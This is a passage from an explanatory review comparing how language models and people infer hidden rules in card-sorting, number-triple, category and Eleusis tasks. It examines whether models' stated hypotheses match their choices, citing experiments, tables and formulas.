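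In their prompt, Hao and colleagues asked for a justification of each choice, which is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud. The human results suggest that such a request would change how a player sorts.

Perry, Potterat and Braff tried something similar with card sorting in *Self-monitoring enhances Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with schizophrenia* (2001). They divided 73 patients into two groups. One group sorted 64 cards under the standard instructions, then sorted another 64 while saying their sorting strategy aloud. Perry and colleagues report that asking patients to do this improved their performance, even without a lesson in how to sort. Practice on the first deck could also have helped.

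Speaking doesn't seem to help everyone. Rossi, Daneluzzo and colleagues (2006), in *The effect of verbalization strategy on wisconsin card sorting test performance*, gave 63 patients with schizophrenia the standard test and a version with verbalisation. They classed the patients as good, poor or "remediable" performers, which allows for people who do badly on both versions. An earlier pilot study, *Information processing strategy to remediate Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in schizophrenia*, used a modified procedure aimed at how patients organise information, and eight of thirteen poor performers became good ones without instruction in the task. Neither result shows that a patient's spoken strategy accurately describes how the patient chose.

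The comparison with models is limited. A silent person can rehearse a rule mentally between cards, while a model that answers directly can rely only on the transcript. A person may also forget what they said earlier, but a model's hypothesis can remain in the transcript word for word until the end of the session. Writing may therefore matter more for a model than speaking does for a person.

### When reasoning makes rules harder to find

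More reasoning doesn't always help a model find a hidden rule. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. In the chess games, one kind of piece might move in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models saw only the moves and had to state each rule in words.

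All the models did well on the ordinary chess rules, but on the invented ones, reasoning models did worse than comparable models that don't reason by default. The table shows the average of the accuracies on the six invented rules.

| Model and condition | Invented rules stated correctly |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 41% |
| GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting | 42% |
| o3, a reasoning model | 17% |
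| o3 with guided reasoning | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with guided reasoning | 41% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference to GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that asking an ordinary model to reason harms its performance. Developers also trained the paired models differently, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule was correct, including its own rules. Three people checked 100 of these judgments, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o every time, but all 100 were of rules stated by o3. GPT-4o didn't judge its own rules in the DeepSeek comparison, which found a difference in the same direction.

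Jin and colleagues explain the harm as an accumulation of errors. They treat the model's current belief as a point at some distance from the true rule and let each reasoning step move it. If *e* is the remaining error, a step changes it to

*e*(new) = (1 − *γα*) × *e*(old) + *γε*

Here *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model revises its belief. *α* is how well the question it generates bears on the true rule, from 1 for a well-chosen question to −1 for a misleading one, and *ε* is random error in the answer. With *γ* at 0.5 and *α* at 0.8, each step leaves 60% of the old error, plus random error. If *α* is −0.4, each step makes the old error 20% larger, so continuing the same reasoning takes the model further from the rule.

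They also claim to prove that error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. Their formula doesn't support this even in the simplest case, where *γ* and *α* are constant and *α* is positive, because the expected squared error then moves steadily towards a fixed level. But the idea that bad steps compound doesn't depend on that proof, and the failed replies are better evidence for it.

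Jin and colleagues classified the failures of three reasoning models and found that unnecessary arithmetic was the most common type in every game, accounting for 40% to 61% of failures. One model calculated the straight-line distance between two chess squares as about 7.28 and concluded that the piece could move to any square within a distance of about 8. The real rule was a straight move followed by a vertical shift of two squares. Other models invented rules with no basis in the moves or generalised from too few examples.

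Guidance reduced these failures. A limit of 1,000 tokens raised o3's average on the invented chess rules from 17% to 30%. The guided condition in the table, which combined this limit with a fixed sequence of steps and an example of reasoning that avoids arithmetic, lifted o3 above GPT-4o. So these models did worse because of what their reasoning contained, and not just because they reasoned.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar harm on Raven's matrices, a test in which the player infers the rules behind a grid and fills in the missing piece. When the pieces were strings of characters and the models chose from eight options, four models did better with reasoning turned off. In the other two formats, the effect was mixed.

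A bad hypothesis has less chance to develop in card sorting than in Jin and colleagues' games. The models in those games got no feedback on the rules they proposed, whereas a card-sorting model gets feedback after every choice. It also has only three rules to consider, unless it starts testing combined rules, as Hao and colleagues' models may have done when the instructions no longer excluded them.

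## Working out which rule a model followed from its choices

To check a written hypothesis against a choice, an examiner has to identify the rule behind the choice without reading the hypothesis, because otherwise the comparison is circular. On trial 3 of the table in the first section, the player matched two red stars to the two green stars, which fits both shape and number. An examiner would probably record this choice as sorting by number after reading "I'll try number", and as sorting by shape after reading "I'll try shape". Either hypothesis would look accurate, whatever had produced the choice.

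### The rules that fit a choice

Let *Kₜ*(*r*) be the key card to which rule *r* sends the card on trial *t*, and let *aₜ* be the key card that the model chose. The rules that fit the choice are then

*Eₜ* = {*r* : *Kₜ*(*r*) = *aₜ*}

A single choice narrows the rule a model followed to the features that the chosen key card shares with the new card. On trial 3, these are shape and number. On trial 4, where the player matched four green triangles to the four blue circles, the only shared feature is number. If the chosen key card shares no feature with the new card, the model followed none of the three rules.

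Agreement is the share of trials on which the stated rule is in *Eₜ*. It's easy to misread because larger sets make agreement more likely. The full deck has 64 cards, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four numbers. On 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of them, each of the three rules leads to a different key card. Four cards are copies of the key cards, so all three rules lead to the same key card. The other 36 match one key card on exactly two features.

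Now suppose that a model always sorts by colour but names one of the three rules at random in its text.

| Type of card | Number of cards | Rules that fit a choice by colour | Chance that a random stated rule agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three rules, three key cards | 24 | colour | 1/3 |
| Only shape and number lead to the same key card | 12 | colour | 1/3 |
| Only colour and shape lead to the same key card | 12 | colour, shape | 2/3 |
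| Only colour and number lead to the same key card | 12 | colour, number | 2/3 |
| All rules lead to the same key card | 4 | colour, shape, number | 1 |

The expected number of agreements is 8 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 32, or 50% of the deck, even though the text is unrelated to the choices. On the 24 unambiguous cards, agreement would be 33%. If a model sorted by colour and wrote "shape" every time, agreement would be 25% over the whole deck but 0% on the unambiguous cards.

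Raw agreement therefore overstates how accurately the text reports the rule the model followed. An examiner can avoid this by counting only unambiguous cards, or by keeping all the cards and comparing the result with the average of |*Eₜ*|/3 (the number of fitting rules divided by three), which is the agreement that random naming would produce with those choices.

A choice can also fit a rule by accident. A model that always picked the green stars would follow no rule, but its choice would fit at least one rule on 37 of the 64 cards, and on 18 of the 24 unambiguous ones. Judged card by card, it would seem to keep changing rules. This is a concern with weak models. De Langis and colleagues found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the number of turns it had spent under the current rule, which is hard to reconcile with a model finding a rule and keeping it. Some of the models they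 tested may not have been following any rule that a stated rule could match.

### The record of an ideal player

An ideal player keeps its rule after "right" and, after "wrong", switches to one still consistent with the feedback. On unambiguous cards, such a player averages 8.5 errors in 64 trials: one before finding the first rule and 1.5 after each of the five rule changes. Luck alone can make a session's total range from 5 to 12, so an examiner needs several sessions to judge how close a player comes to ideal play. With the full deck, the ideal average falls to a little under 8, because "wrong" on an ambiguous card can eliminate two rules at once. This is still close to the 8.3 errors that Hao and colleagues report for Claude when it reasoned about cards in words.

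Agreement can also be high when a model always names the rule it followed on the previous card. Suppose that such a model sorts like the ideal player. It needs an average of 11.5 cards per rule, with ten correct matches and 1.5 errors. The named rule is wrong only when the model has just switched rules, which happens on an average of 1.5 of those cards. Agreement on unambiguous cards would therefore be 87%.

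All the disagreements would come right after the verdict "wrong", so agreement would be 0% on those cards and 100% on the rest. An examiner who wants to know whether a model's hypotheses change when its choices do should report agreement separately for the cards that follow an error. An overall figure mostly reflects long stretches in which nothing changes and almost any sensible text would agree with the choices.

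The timing of the model's hypothesis also matters. Hislop (1967), in *Verbal Control and the Descriptive Completeness of Rules in Concept-Identification Tasks*, points out that a player who has already seen the card can pick a rule to suit it, or invent one to justify a placement already decided on. He therefore had some participants state their rule before they saw the next card. In the usual chain-of-thought set-up, the model sees the new card before writing its hypothesis, so high agreement between its stated rules and its placements could arise in the same way. Asking for the hypothesis before showing the card would rule this out.

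### Choices without verdicts

Levine (1966), in *Hypothesis behavior by humans during discrimination learning*, inferred people's hypotheses from their choices by using blank trials, in which a participant makes a choice but isn't told whether it was correct. This gives the participant no reason to change hypothesis, so all the choices in a run of blank trials should follow the same one. With carefully selected stimuli, the experimenter can identify that hypothesis from the choices.

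Halff (1971), in *The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals*, explains the method and repeats it with 40 students. Each display showed two patterns that were opposites on eight features, such as letter, size and position. In each problem, one value of one feature, such as "large", was correct, which gives 16 possible hypotheses. The students made six choices with feedback, each followed by five blank trials, which had no feedback. Five choices between two patterns can produce 32 sequences. Sixteen of these fit exactly one hypothesis each and the other 16 fit none, so someone pressing buttons at random would appear to follow a hypothesis half the time.

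The table compares Halff's results with the figures he gives for Levine's earlier work.

| Measure | Levine | Halff's four groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs of blank trials that fit one hypothesis | about 91% | 94–96% |
| Next choice with a verdict follows that hypothesis | about 95% | 94–97% |
| Hypothesis kept after "right" | about 94% | 90–95% |
| Hypothesis dropped after "wrong" | about 99% | 95–99% |

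The second row matters most for the method, because the inferred hypothesis wouldn't predict the next choice so well if the experimenter had just read a pattern into the choices. But Halff's students had done twelve practice problems, and he paid them a bonus for each errorless run of blank trials and told them that mixing solutions would cause at least one error. The results therefore show how consistently people can follow a hypothesis when they have good reason to, and a less motivated player may be much less consistent.

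Blank trials can also reveal why a player makes errors. Halff showed some students the correct pattern again after an error. Their next hypothesis fitted the feedback they had just received about 98% of the time, compared with 87–89% for students who didn't get a second look. Students in the second group were more likely to choose a hypothesis that the last trial had ruled out, probably because they had forgotten what was on the screen. An error count alone couldn't have distinguished these mistakes from unlucky guesses.

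Kenoyer (1970), in *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*, notes that Levine also fixed the verdicts in advance. Kenoyer says Levine's research led to the rejection of sampling with replacement, the assumption that a learner who rejects a hypothesis puts it back among the candidates and may draw it again immediately.

Researchers can instead ask people for their hypothesis. Karpf and Levine (1971) compared the two approaches in *Blank-trial probes and introtacts in human discrimination learning*. An introtact is a hypothesis that the participant states aloud during the task, so it corresponds to a model's stated rule. It can be compared with the rule the participant followed, which is inferred from their choices on blank trials.

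Asking people to state their rule can change which rule they follow, especially if they are children. Cantor and Spiker (1977), in *Dimensional fixation with introtacts in kindergarten children*, gave children who preferred colour or shape a task in which size was the relevant feature. Those who had to state a hypothesis before each choice did worse than those who didn't, and their attention seemed to stay on the feature they had named first. With older children, Moss (1976), in *The Developmental Effects of Irrelevant Information on Problem Solving Strategies*, found a small difference in the other direction. Third graders who answered spoken questions used the most efficient strategy slightly more often than elementary school children in an earlier study with blank trials. Moss suggests that speaking reduced the load on memory, but other differences between the two studies' groups could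 also explain the result.

Blank trials work even better with language models than with people. A person remembers the blank trials, but a program can copy the transcript, add one new card to the copy, record the model's choice and delete the copy, leaving the original session unchanged. A single unambiguous card separates the three rules, and two or three cards, each on its own copy, would show whether the model follows one of them consistently. A model choosing at random among the key cards would have a 3 in 16 chance (19%) of fitting a single rule on two cards, and a 3 in 64 chance (5%) on three.

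Each copy has to use the same request as the real session, because a model may sort quite differently when it answers directly. If the model writes out its reasoning on each copy, its hypotheses may differ between copies. Right after colour has failed, for example, half the copies might follow shape and half number, which would show that the model hadn't settled on a rule before it started to write.

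### Attention weights

The blank-trial method assumes that a player holds one hypothesis at a time. A model that Bishara, Kruschke and colleagues published in 2010 assumes instead that the player pays some degree of attention to each feature. A few equations update that attention after each verdict, and researchers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the player's choices as well as possible. Steinke, Lange and Kopp (2020), in *Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance*, describe it as an account of card sorting driven by feedback.

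The player has three attention weights, for colour, shape and number, which add up to 1. Each verdict produces a signal, which also adds up to 1. After "right", the signal goes to the features on which the new card matched the chosen key card. After "wrong", it goes to the other features. The weights then move towards the signal:

new weights = (1 − *R*) × old weights + *R* × signal, after "right"

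new weights = (1 − *P*) × old weights + *P* × signal, after "wrong"

*R* and *P* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly the player reacts to each verdict. When several features share the signal, *F* determines how strongly the split favors the feature that already had the most attention. The fourth parameter, *D*, is an exponent applied to each weight. The probability of choosing a key card is the sum of the resulting values for the features on which that card matches, divided by the sum for all three features. When *D* is high, the player nearly always chooses by the feature with the largest weight, but when *D* is close to 0, the weights hardly matter.

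Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, fitted these equations to 80% of an existing dataset from 375 undergraduates. All the cards were unambiguous. The best single set of values for the whole group was *R* = 0.967, *P* = 0.656, *D* = 0.41 and *F* = 0.05.

The next table applies these values to a player who has sorted by colour for a long time before the rule changes to number. The player tries colour, then shape, then number.

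| Latest verdict | Weights for colour, shape, number | Chance of sorting next by colour, shape, number | The same chances for an ideal player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| colour "right", many times | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| colour "wrong" | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 34%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| shape "wrong" | 0.45, 0.11, 0.44 | 39%, 22%, 39% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| number "right" | 0.01, 0.00, 0.98 | 14%, 8%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

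The third row shows how attention weights differ from hypotheses. By then, the verdicts have ruled out both colour and shape. But "wrong" for shape sends half the signal to colour, so colour becomes as likely a choice as number. The equations cannot record that colour has already failed. A player who had written "colour failed, and so did shape" and used that sentence would choose number.

Namazova and colleagues used the same four values for everyone, so the chances in the table average over people who switch reliably and people who don't. The undergraduates didn't necessarily forget their last error so easily. With values fitted to each person, the model would describe individuals better, but it still wouldn't contain a list of rejected rules.

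The equations also assign zero probability to any key card that shares no feature with the new card. Some of the language models that sort no better than chance probably choose such cards often. Fitting the equations to their choices would require an extra parameter for random guesses.

### Predicting a player and playing like one

Namazova and colleagues used the attention model as a benchmark for Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on human data from 160 experiments to imitate participants. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test wasn't one of those experiments. In the version Namazova and colleagues used, the feedback was "REPEAT" or "SWITCH" instead of "right" or "wrong", and sessions lasted up to 250 trials.

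Two tests compared Centaur with the attention model on the 20% of participants left out of the fit. In the predictive test, Centaur read a real participant's earlier choices and verdicts and predicted the next choice. In the generative test, it sorted the cards itself and received verdicts on its own choices. The attention model did better in both. When Centaur sorted the cards itself, it made substantially more errors than people did, both by repeating a rule after "SWITCH" and by abandoning one after "REPEAT".

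These are separate tests because a poor imitation of a player can still predict well. In the earlier example of the ideal player, someone who always predicts that the player will use the same rule as on the last card will be right 87% of the time on unambiguous cards. But a player who sorted this way would never change rules. Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in a simpler task, in which the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model, but when it made the choices itself, it adapted less well to the change and in some runs never switched.

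A fitted model that captures how a language model sorts should predict the language model's choices and, when run on its own, reproduce its errors after a rule change. Passing both tests still wouldn't single out one mechanism. Steinke, Lange and Kopp propose a rival to the attention model for the same task, and *A Bayesian brain model of adaptive behavior* (D'Alessandro, Radev and colleagues, 2020) explains card-sorting choices as the result of updating beliefs according to probability theory. These accounts describe different processes but start from the same kind of record of cards, choices and feedback.

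In *Modeling the Evolution of Beliefs Using an Attentional Focus Mechanism*, Marković, Gläscher and colleagues (2015) used bets instead of choices to measure beliefs, because they thought choices gave too little information. In their task, 22 students watched an experimenter choose between two cards and had to work out which feature guided the choices. On each trial, they divided 20 dollars among colour, shape and direction of motion by moving a cursor inside a triangle. At the end, they received the amount they had bet on the correct feature in one randomly selected trial. The bets measured how strongly each student believed in each feature, whereas a choice of card would have shown only the student's favourite.

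An examiner could ask a language model for percentages in the same way. But the model's answer would be more text that might not match what drives its choice, and the model would lose no money for answering carelessly.

A fitted model is probably most useful for finding the trials on which the text could add information about the choice. After a long run of "right", the record of choices and verdicts already predicts the next choice almost perfectly, so a stated rule that also predicts it adds little. After the first "wrong", the record leaves two rules that a sensible player could try. If the language model writes "number" on some of these occasions and "shape" on others, and its choice matches the text nearly every time, the text adds information that the record lacks. Agreement on these trials is therefore much better evidence than agreement over a whole session, though it doesn't prove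 that the stated rule produced the choice.

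## Models that announce a rule while they are still testing it

None of the card-sorting studies reports how often a model's stated rule agreed with its next choice. Studies of other rule-search games come closer, because the model has to name its current hypothesis between tests, so a program can compare each hypothesis with the next move. But a mismatch means something different in those games, because a player who can test an example without claiming that it fits the rule may have good reason to test one that doesn't fit its hypothesis.

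### Announcing and checking

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was only that the numbers increase, but people tended to guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and propose triples like 8, 10, 12 to test it. Only 6 of the 29 participants named the right rule at their first attempt. Psychologists call this preference for tests that fit one's own hypothesis confirmation bias.

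In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the task with 16 hidden rules, such as "descending" or "all prime numbers". The model alternates between announce turns, when it states its guess at the rule in one short sentence and gets no feedback, and check turns, when it proposes three whole numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. Each game has 45 checks, and each model played 80 games. The transcript keeps the announcements, triples and verdicts, but not the long reasoning that reasoning models write before answering. Another language model translates the latest announcement into a small program that tests whether a triple fits it.

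The shares of fitting tests in the table are calculated from the ratios that Jhaveri and colleagues publish. The last two columns show results when the model received an "opposites" prompt instead of the standard one.

| Model | Tests that fit the announced rule | Games solved | Tests that fit, opposites prompt | Games solved, opposites prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 73% | 57% | 78% |
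| QwQ-32B | 73% | 50% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 88% | 41% | 65% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 76% | 35% | 68% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 84% | 34% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 87% | 21% | 74% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67% | 33% | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 58% | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 21% | 67% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 11% | 86% | 16% |
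| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 74% | 6% | 77% | 6% |

With the standard prompt, between 58% and 88% of the tests fitted the rule that the model had just announced. Random triples would fit many of these rules much less often. For example, only one in eight would fit "all odd". So the tests are related to the announced rules, but the model may not have used those rules to choose its tests. The opening triple normally fits the first rule the model announces, so a model that only varied that triple slightly would often produce another that fits, without using the rule it had announced.

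Tests that break the announced rule are even harder to interpret, because the model could be deliberately trying to refute the rule or could have lost track of it. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B broke its announced rule in 42% of its tests, more than any other model with the standard prompt, but solved only 23% of its games. With reasoning on, it broke its rule in 16% of tests and solved 34% of games. Many of the rule-breaking tests it proposed without reasoning were probably not part of any strategy.

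GPT-4o gained little from its tests. It solved nine of 80 games, and in all nine its first announcement, made before any test, was correct. In the other 71 games, 45 tests never led it to the right rule.

Given the same evidence, the model might also have announced a different rule. Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 announcements by Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and had the model announce a rule ten more times from each transcript. On average, 82% of the new announcements agreed with the original. Some hypotheses may also be missing from the record. In a sample of the games, reasoning models broke the required format on 36% to 47% of turns, most often by stating a rule when the program had asked for a triple. The program discarded these replies and asked again, so a rule that the model revised between announcement and test could have been lost.

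### Tests that can't expose a mistake

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that testing examples that fit one's hypothesis can be a good strategy, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

If the hypothesis is "even numbers going up by two" and the true rule is "increasing", every triple that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule and gets a yes. Only a triple that breaks the hypothesis, such as 1, 5, 20, can show that it is too narrow. But if the hypothesis is "all odd" and the true rule is "all end in 1", the triple 3, 5, 7 fits the hypothesis and gets a no, which refutes the hypothesis.

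Often neither the announced rule nor the hidden rule contains the other. In a sample game that Jhaveri and colleagues print, the opening triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. The model announces that the second and third numbers are equal, then tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. It gets a yes both times because each triple also fits the hidden rule. It could have refuted its rule by testing 3, 5, 5, which fits the announced rule but not the hidden one.

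Jhaveri and colleagues would still count 3, 5, 5 as a confirming test. They reply to Klayman and Ha's argument that their hidden rules are generally broad, but that is doubtful for some of the rules they used, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". Their measure of confirmation bias therefore includes some tests that could have exposed a wrong rule.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) addresses this by using examples that suggest a hypothesis narrower than the truth. A player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier when the hidden category is "animals". On every turn, the player proposes three more items and gives its current hypothesis and its reason for choosing them. "Vertebrates" would be a natural first hypothesis, and testing only vertebrates can't show that it is too narrow.

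GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of the twelve models, solved 75% of its 100 games, but only 27% of its tests fitted its own stated hypothesis. Among the ordinary models, between 66% and 82% of tests fitted the stated hypothesis, and none of these models solved more than 41% of games. Each model also gave the verdicts, in separate requests, but an analysis of all 1,200 games found no clear effect of wrong verdicts on success. Scoring these games by how often tests agreed with the stated hypothesis, as one would in card sorting, would rank the most successful model near the bottom.

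### After a verdict contradicts the rule

A refutation is useful only if the model then finds a better rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues estimate that 27% of GPT-5-Nano's tests refuted its hypothesis, compared with 18% of Llama-4-Maverick's. GPT-5-Nano had more chances to correct itself, but it solved 12% of its games, while Llama-4-Maverick solved about a third.

Failed games also contained stranger hypotheses. In 92% of the games it failed, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as that all the items start with the same letter. This is partly because failed games run to the limit of 20 turns, which gives the model more opportunities to propose something odd. Still, these hypotheses show that the model tried rules beyond its first idea, some of them further from the truth.

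The closest counterpart to perseverative errors in card sorting would be the share of refuted announcements that the model repeats on its next turn. Neither the share of fitting tests nor the share of refuting verdicts measures this. Jhaveri and colleagues' online transcripts should contain the data needed to calculate it.

### A prompt that asks for opposites

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed the opposites prompt from research on people. It tells the model to pick one feature of an example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and check whether that triple also fits the hidden rule. If it does, the feature probably doesn't matter. For the triple 2, 4, 6, a model might reverse the order and try 6, 4, 2.

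The six reasoning models solved an average of 42% of games with the standard prompt and 55% with this one, and more of their tests broke the announced rule. The five ordinary models' average rose from 19% to 25%, without a reliable change in how often their tests broke the rule. QwQ-32B solved nine percentage points more games even though the share of its tests that fit the announced rule stayed at 73%. The prompt must therefore help partly in other ways, perhaps by making the tests more varied.

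Training produced similar gains. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on check turns it had written under the opposites prompt in games with other hidden rules. With the standard prompt, it then solved 64% of games, up from 41%. Its announcements improved even though they had trained it only on choosing tests. The training examples included the reasoning before each test, so the model may also have learned to reason better about the evidence.

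In a check closer to card sorting, they gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of twelve possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests for the two larger models. But Qwen3-14B solved 79% of games with either prompt, and Qwen3-32B rose only from 77% to 79%. A model seems to depend much less on looking for counterexamples when it is given the possible rules, as it is in card sorting, where the instructions name all three.

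### Putting a number on a hypothesis

The statement "the rule is number" doesn't show whether a model is nearly certain or guessing. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) asked models how confident they were, as a number. His benchmark for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adapts Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. The player holds twelve ordinary playing cards and plays one per turn. The program accepts or rejects the card according to a secret rule, such as "only red cards" or "colours must alternate".

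On every turn, the model must give a short summary of its reasoning, the card it plays, its tentative rule, and a confidence from 0 to 10, and must decide whether to guess the rule formally. A confidence of 7 means a 70% chance that the tentative rule is correct. The next prompt includes the model's plays and reasoning from the previous three turns.

A round lasts at most 30 turns, and a correct guess scores

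(31 − turns used) − 2 × wrong guesses

A model that names the rule on turn 10 after one wrong guess therefore gets 19 points. Guessing now instead of next turn saves one point if the rule is right and loses two if it is wrong. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing now raises its expected score when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 67%.

Another language model turns each guess into code, and the program compares it with the secret rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. A guess counts as correct if the two rules accept the same cards from then on. For example, if the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red, "only red cards" is a correct guess because only red cards can follow. Similarly, an examiner in a card-sorting task can't tell which of two rules is being followed if both lead to the same choices.

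Louapre tested fifteen models, counting two reasoning settings of Gemini 3 Flash separately, on 26 rules played three times each. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. Nearly all the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their tentative rule was often right only about 20% of the time. A guess with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.4 points on average, but one with a 20% chance loses 1.4.

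That 20% doesn't mean the models rarely found the rule. A correct guess ends the round, while a model with a wrong rule can keep stating it with high confidence for many turns, and each of those turns is counted. A well-calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, would have reported lower confidence on those turns.

Most models rarely guessed when their confidence was below 8, so they were more cautious than their own confidence ratings justified. This caution partly offset their overconfidence. With low reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash guessed only a third of the time even at a confidence of 9.

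To compare styles of play, Louapre subtracts the points a model loses by waiting from the points it loses through wrong guesses. A model is waiting when it has written down the correct rule but hasn't yet guessed it. The last column of the table shows this difference, calculated from the averages he reports.

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Turns spent waiting with the correct rule | Boldness index |
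| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 4.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 3.5 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | about 1 | about 2 | about 0 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 Pro was not overconfident. Its stated confidence was close to its real accuracy, and slightly too low at 8 and 9. It eventually solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth because it waited so long to guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed too early and lost many points through wrong guesses. Judged only by its formal guesses, GPT-5.2 Pro would seem to have found the rules late, but it had written most of them down several turns earlier.

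The tentative rules also show a kind of error that can't be seen from a score. In one round, the secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes and then two nines. Claude Haiku 4.5's tentative rule included this but added conditions about suits and positions that happened to fit the cards so far. The extra conditions made the rule wrong for later cards.

Louapre notes that he hasn't analysed whether the models chose cards to challenge their tentative rules or just to confirm them. One printed reply shows why that analysis would be worth doing. The model suspects that each card must have the same rank as the one before, and plays the four of clubs after the four of spades. Both cards are black, so if the program accepts the card, the rule could still be "only black cards".

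### When every choice is also an answer

In Eleusis, a player whose card is rejected loses only the turn, but in card sorting a wrong match counts as an error. The examiner also deals the card to be tested, so the player can choose only the key card, and that choice serves as both an answer and a test.

This removes the main reason for acting against one's own hypothesis. If shape and number are the two rules still possible and they lead to different key cards, matching by either one shows which is correct, whether the feedback is "right" or "wrong". A player who thinks shape is more likely should therefore match by shape. Choosing a key card that fits neither rule would always get "wrong" and give no new information. When three rules remain, following the most likely one is also at least as informative as any other choice.

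A card-sorting model that writes "shape" and then matches by number therefore can't be running a clever test. Either it made a mistake in applying the rule, or something other than that rule produced the choice. A model's choices can fail to match its text even when the text is accurate. In a different kind of task, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 161 cases in which a model's preferred action changed from the best one to a worse one. In 66 of them, all six of the model's reports about the current situation remained correct.

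Confirmation bias also does less harm in card sorting, because colour, shape and number overlap without one containing another. A model that always follows a wrong stated rule will soon sort a card incorrectly, so the mistake stays hidden only while the cards are ambiguous. The next table shows an invented session from its first card. The hidden rule is shape, but the model's stated rule is colour.

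| Trial | New card | Colour, shape and number would send it to | Stated rule | Choice | Feedback | Rules still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one green star | green stars, green stars, red triangle | colour | green stars | right | colour, shape |
| 2 | four yellow crosses | yellow crosses, yellow crosses, blue circles | colour | yellow crosses | right | colour, shape |
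| 3 | two blue triangles | blue circles, red triangle, green stars | colour | blue circles | wrong | shape |

After trial 2, the model might write that colour has worked twice and that it is 90% sure of that rule. The rule agrees with both of its choices and fits all the feedback, but the rule is wrong. If the three rules were equally likely at the start, the model should be 50% confident in colour after trial 1, because the feedback ruled out only number. It should still be 50% confident after trial 2, because colour and shape both predicted that the choice would be marked right. No other choice on trial 2 would have distinguished the two rules, because any other key card would have been marked wrong under both.

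The mistake ends on trial 3, with the first card that goes in a different place when sorted by colour than when sorted by shape. Only a quarter of the full deck goes in the same place under both rules, so such a mistake seldom lasts more than a few trials. In the number-triple game, however, a model can keep a rule that is too narrow through all 45 tests if it checks only examples that fit the rule.

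Card sorting would also allow a stricter test of confidence than Eleusis does. Louapre can compare a model's confidence with how often its rules are right, but only over many turns. In card sorting, an examiner can calculate the justified confidence on each trial from the rules still possible, at least until the rule might have changed. Hao and colleagues asked their models for a hypothesis but not for a confidence figure. Asking for both would show whether a model that writes "colour" is making a fair guess or treating two uninformative "right" responses as proof.

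## Stating a rule and applying it as separate abilities

A card sorter has to find the rule and then apply it to each card. People and language models can do one without the other. A model that states one rule and sorts by another may have failed to apply the rule it stated, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the text misreports how the model sorts.

### Knowing the new rule and keeping the old one

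Milner's 1963 study, *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, is the classic evidence that brain damage can leave people stuck on an old rule. According to a Spanish-language summary, she tested 71 patients before and after epilepsy surgery, and another 23 long after theirs. None of the patients with damage to the dorsolateral frontal lobe got past the third round, whichever side the damage was on.

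These results describe how the patients sorted but not whether they knew the new rule. A patient who keeps sorting by colour may not have worked it out, or may know it and sort by colour anyway.

The psychologists Zelazo, Frye and Rapus separated these possibilities in 1996 by telling the players the rule. In their game for young children, a child first sorts cards by one feature, such as colour. The experimenter then says the game has changed to shape and keeps reminding the child of the new rule. Most three-year-olds go on sorting by colour, while most four- and five-year-olds can switch. The younger children have still taken in the new rule. According to Blackwell (2009), they correctly point to the red truck when asked where trucks go, but they put a blue truck with the blue flower when asked to sort it.

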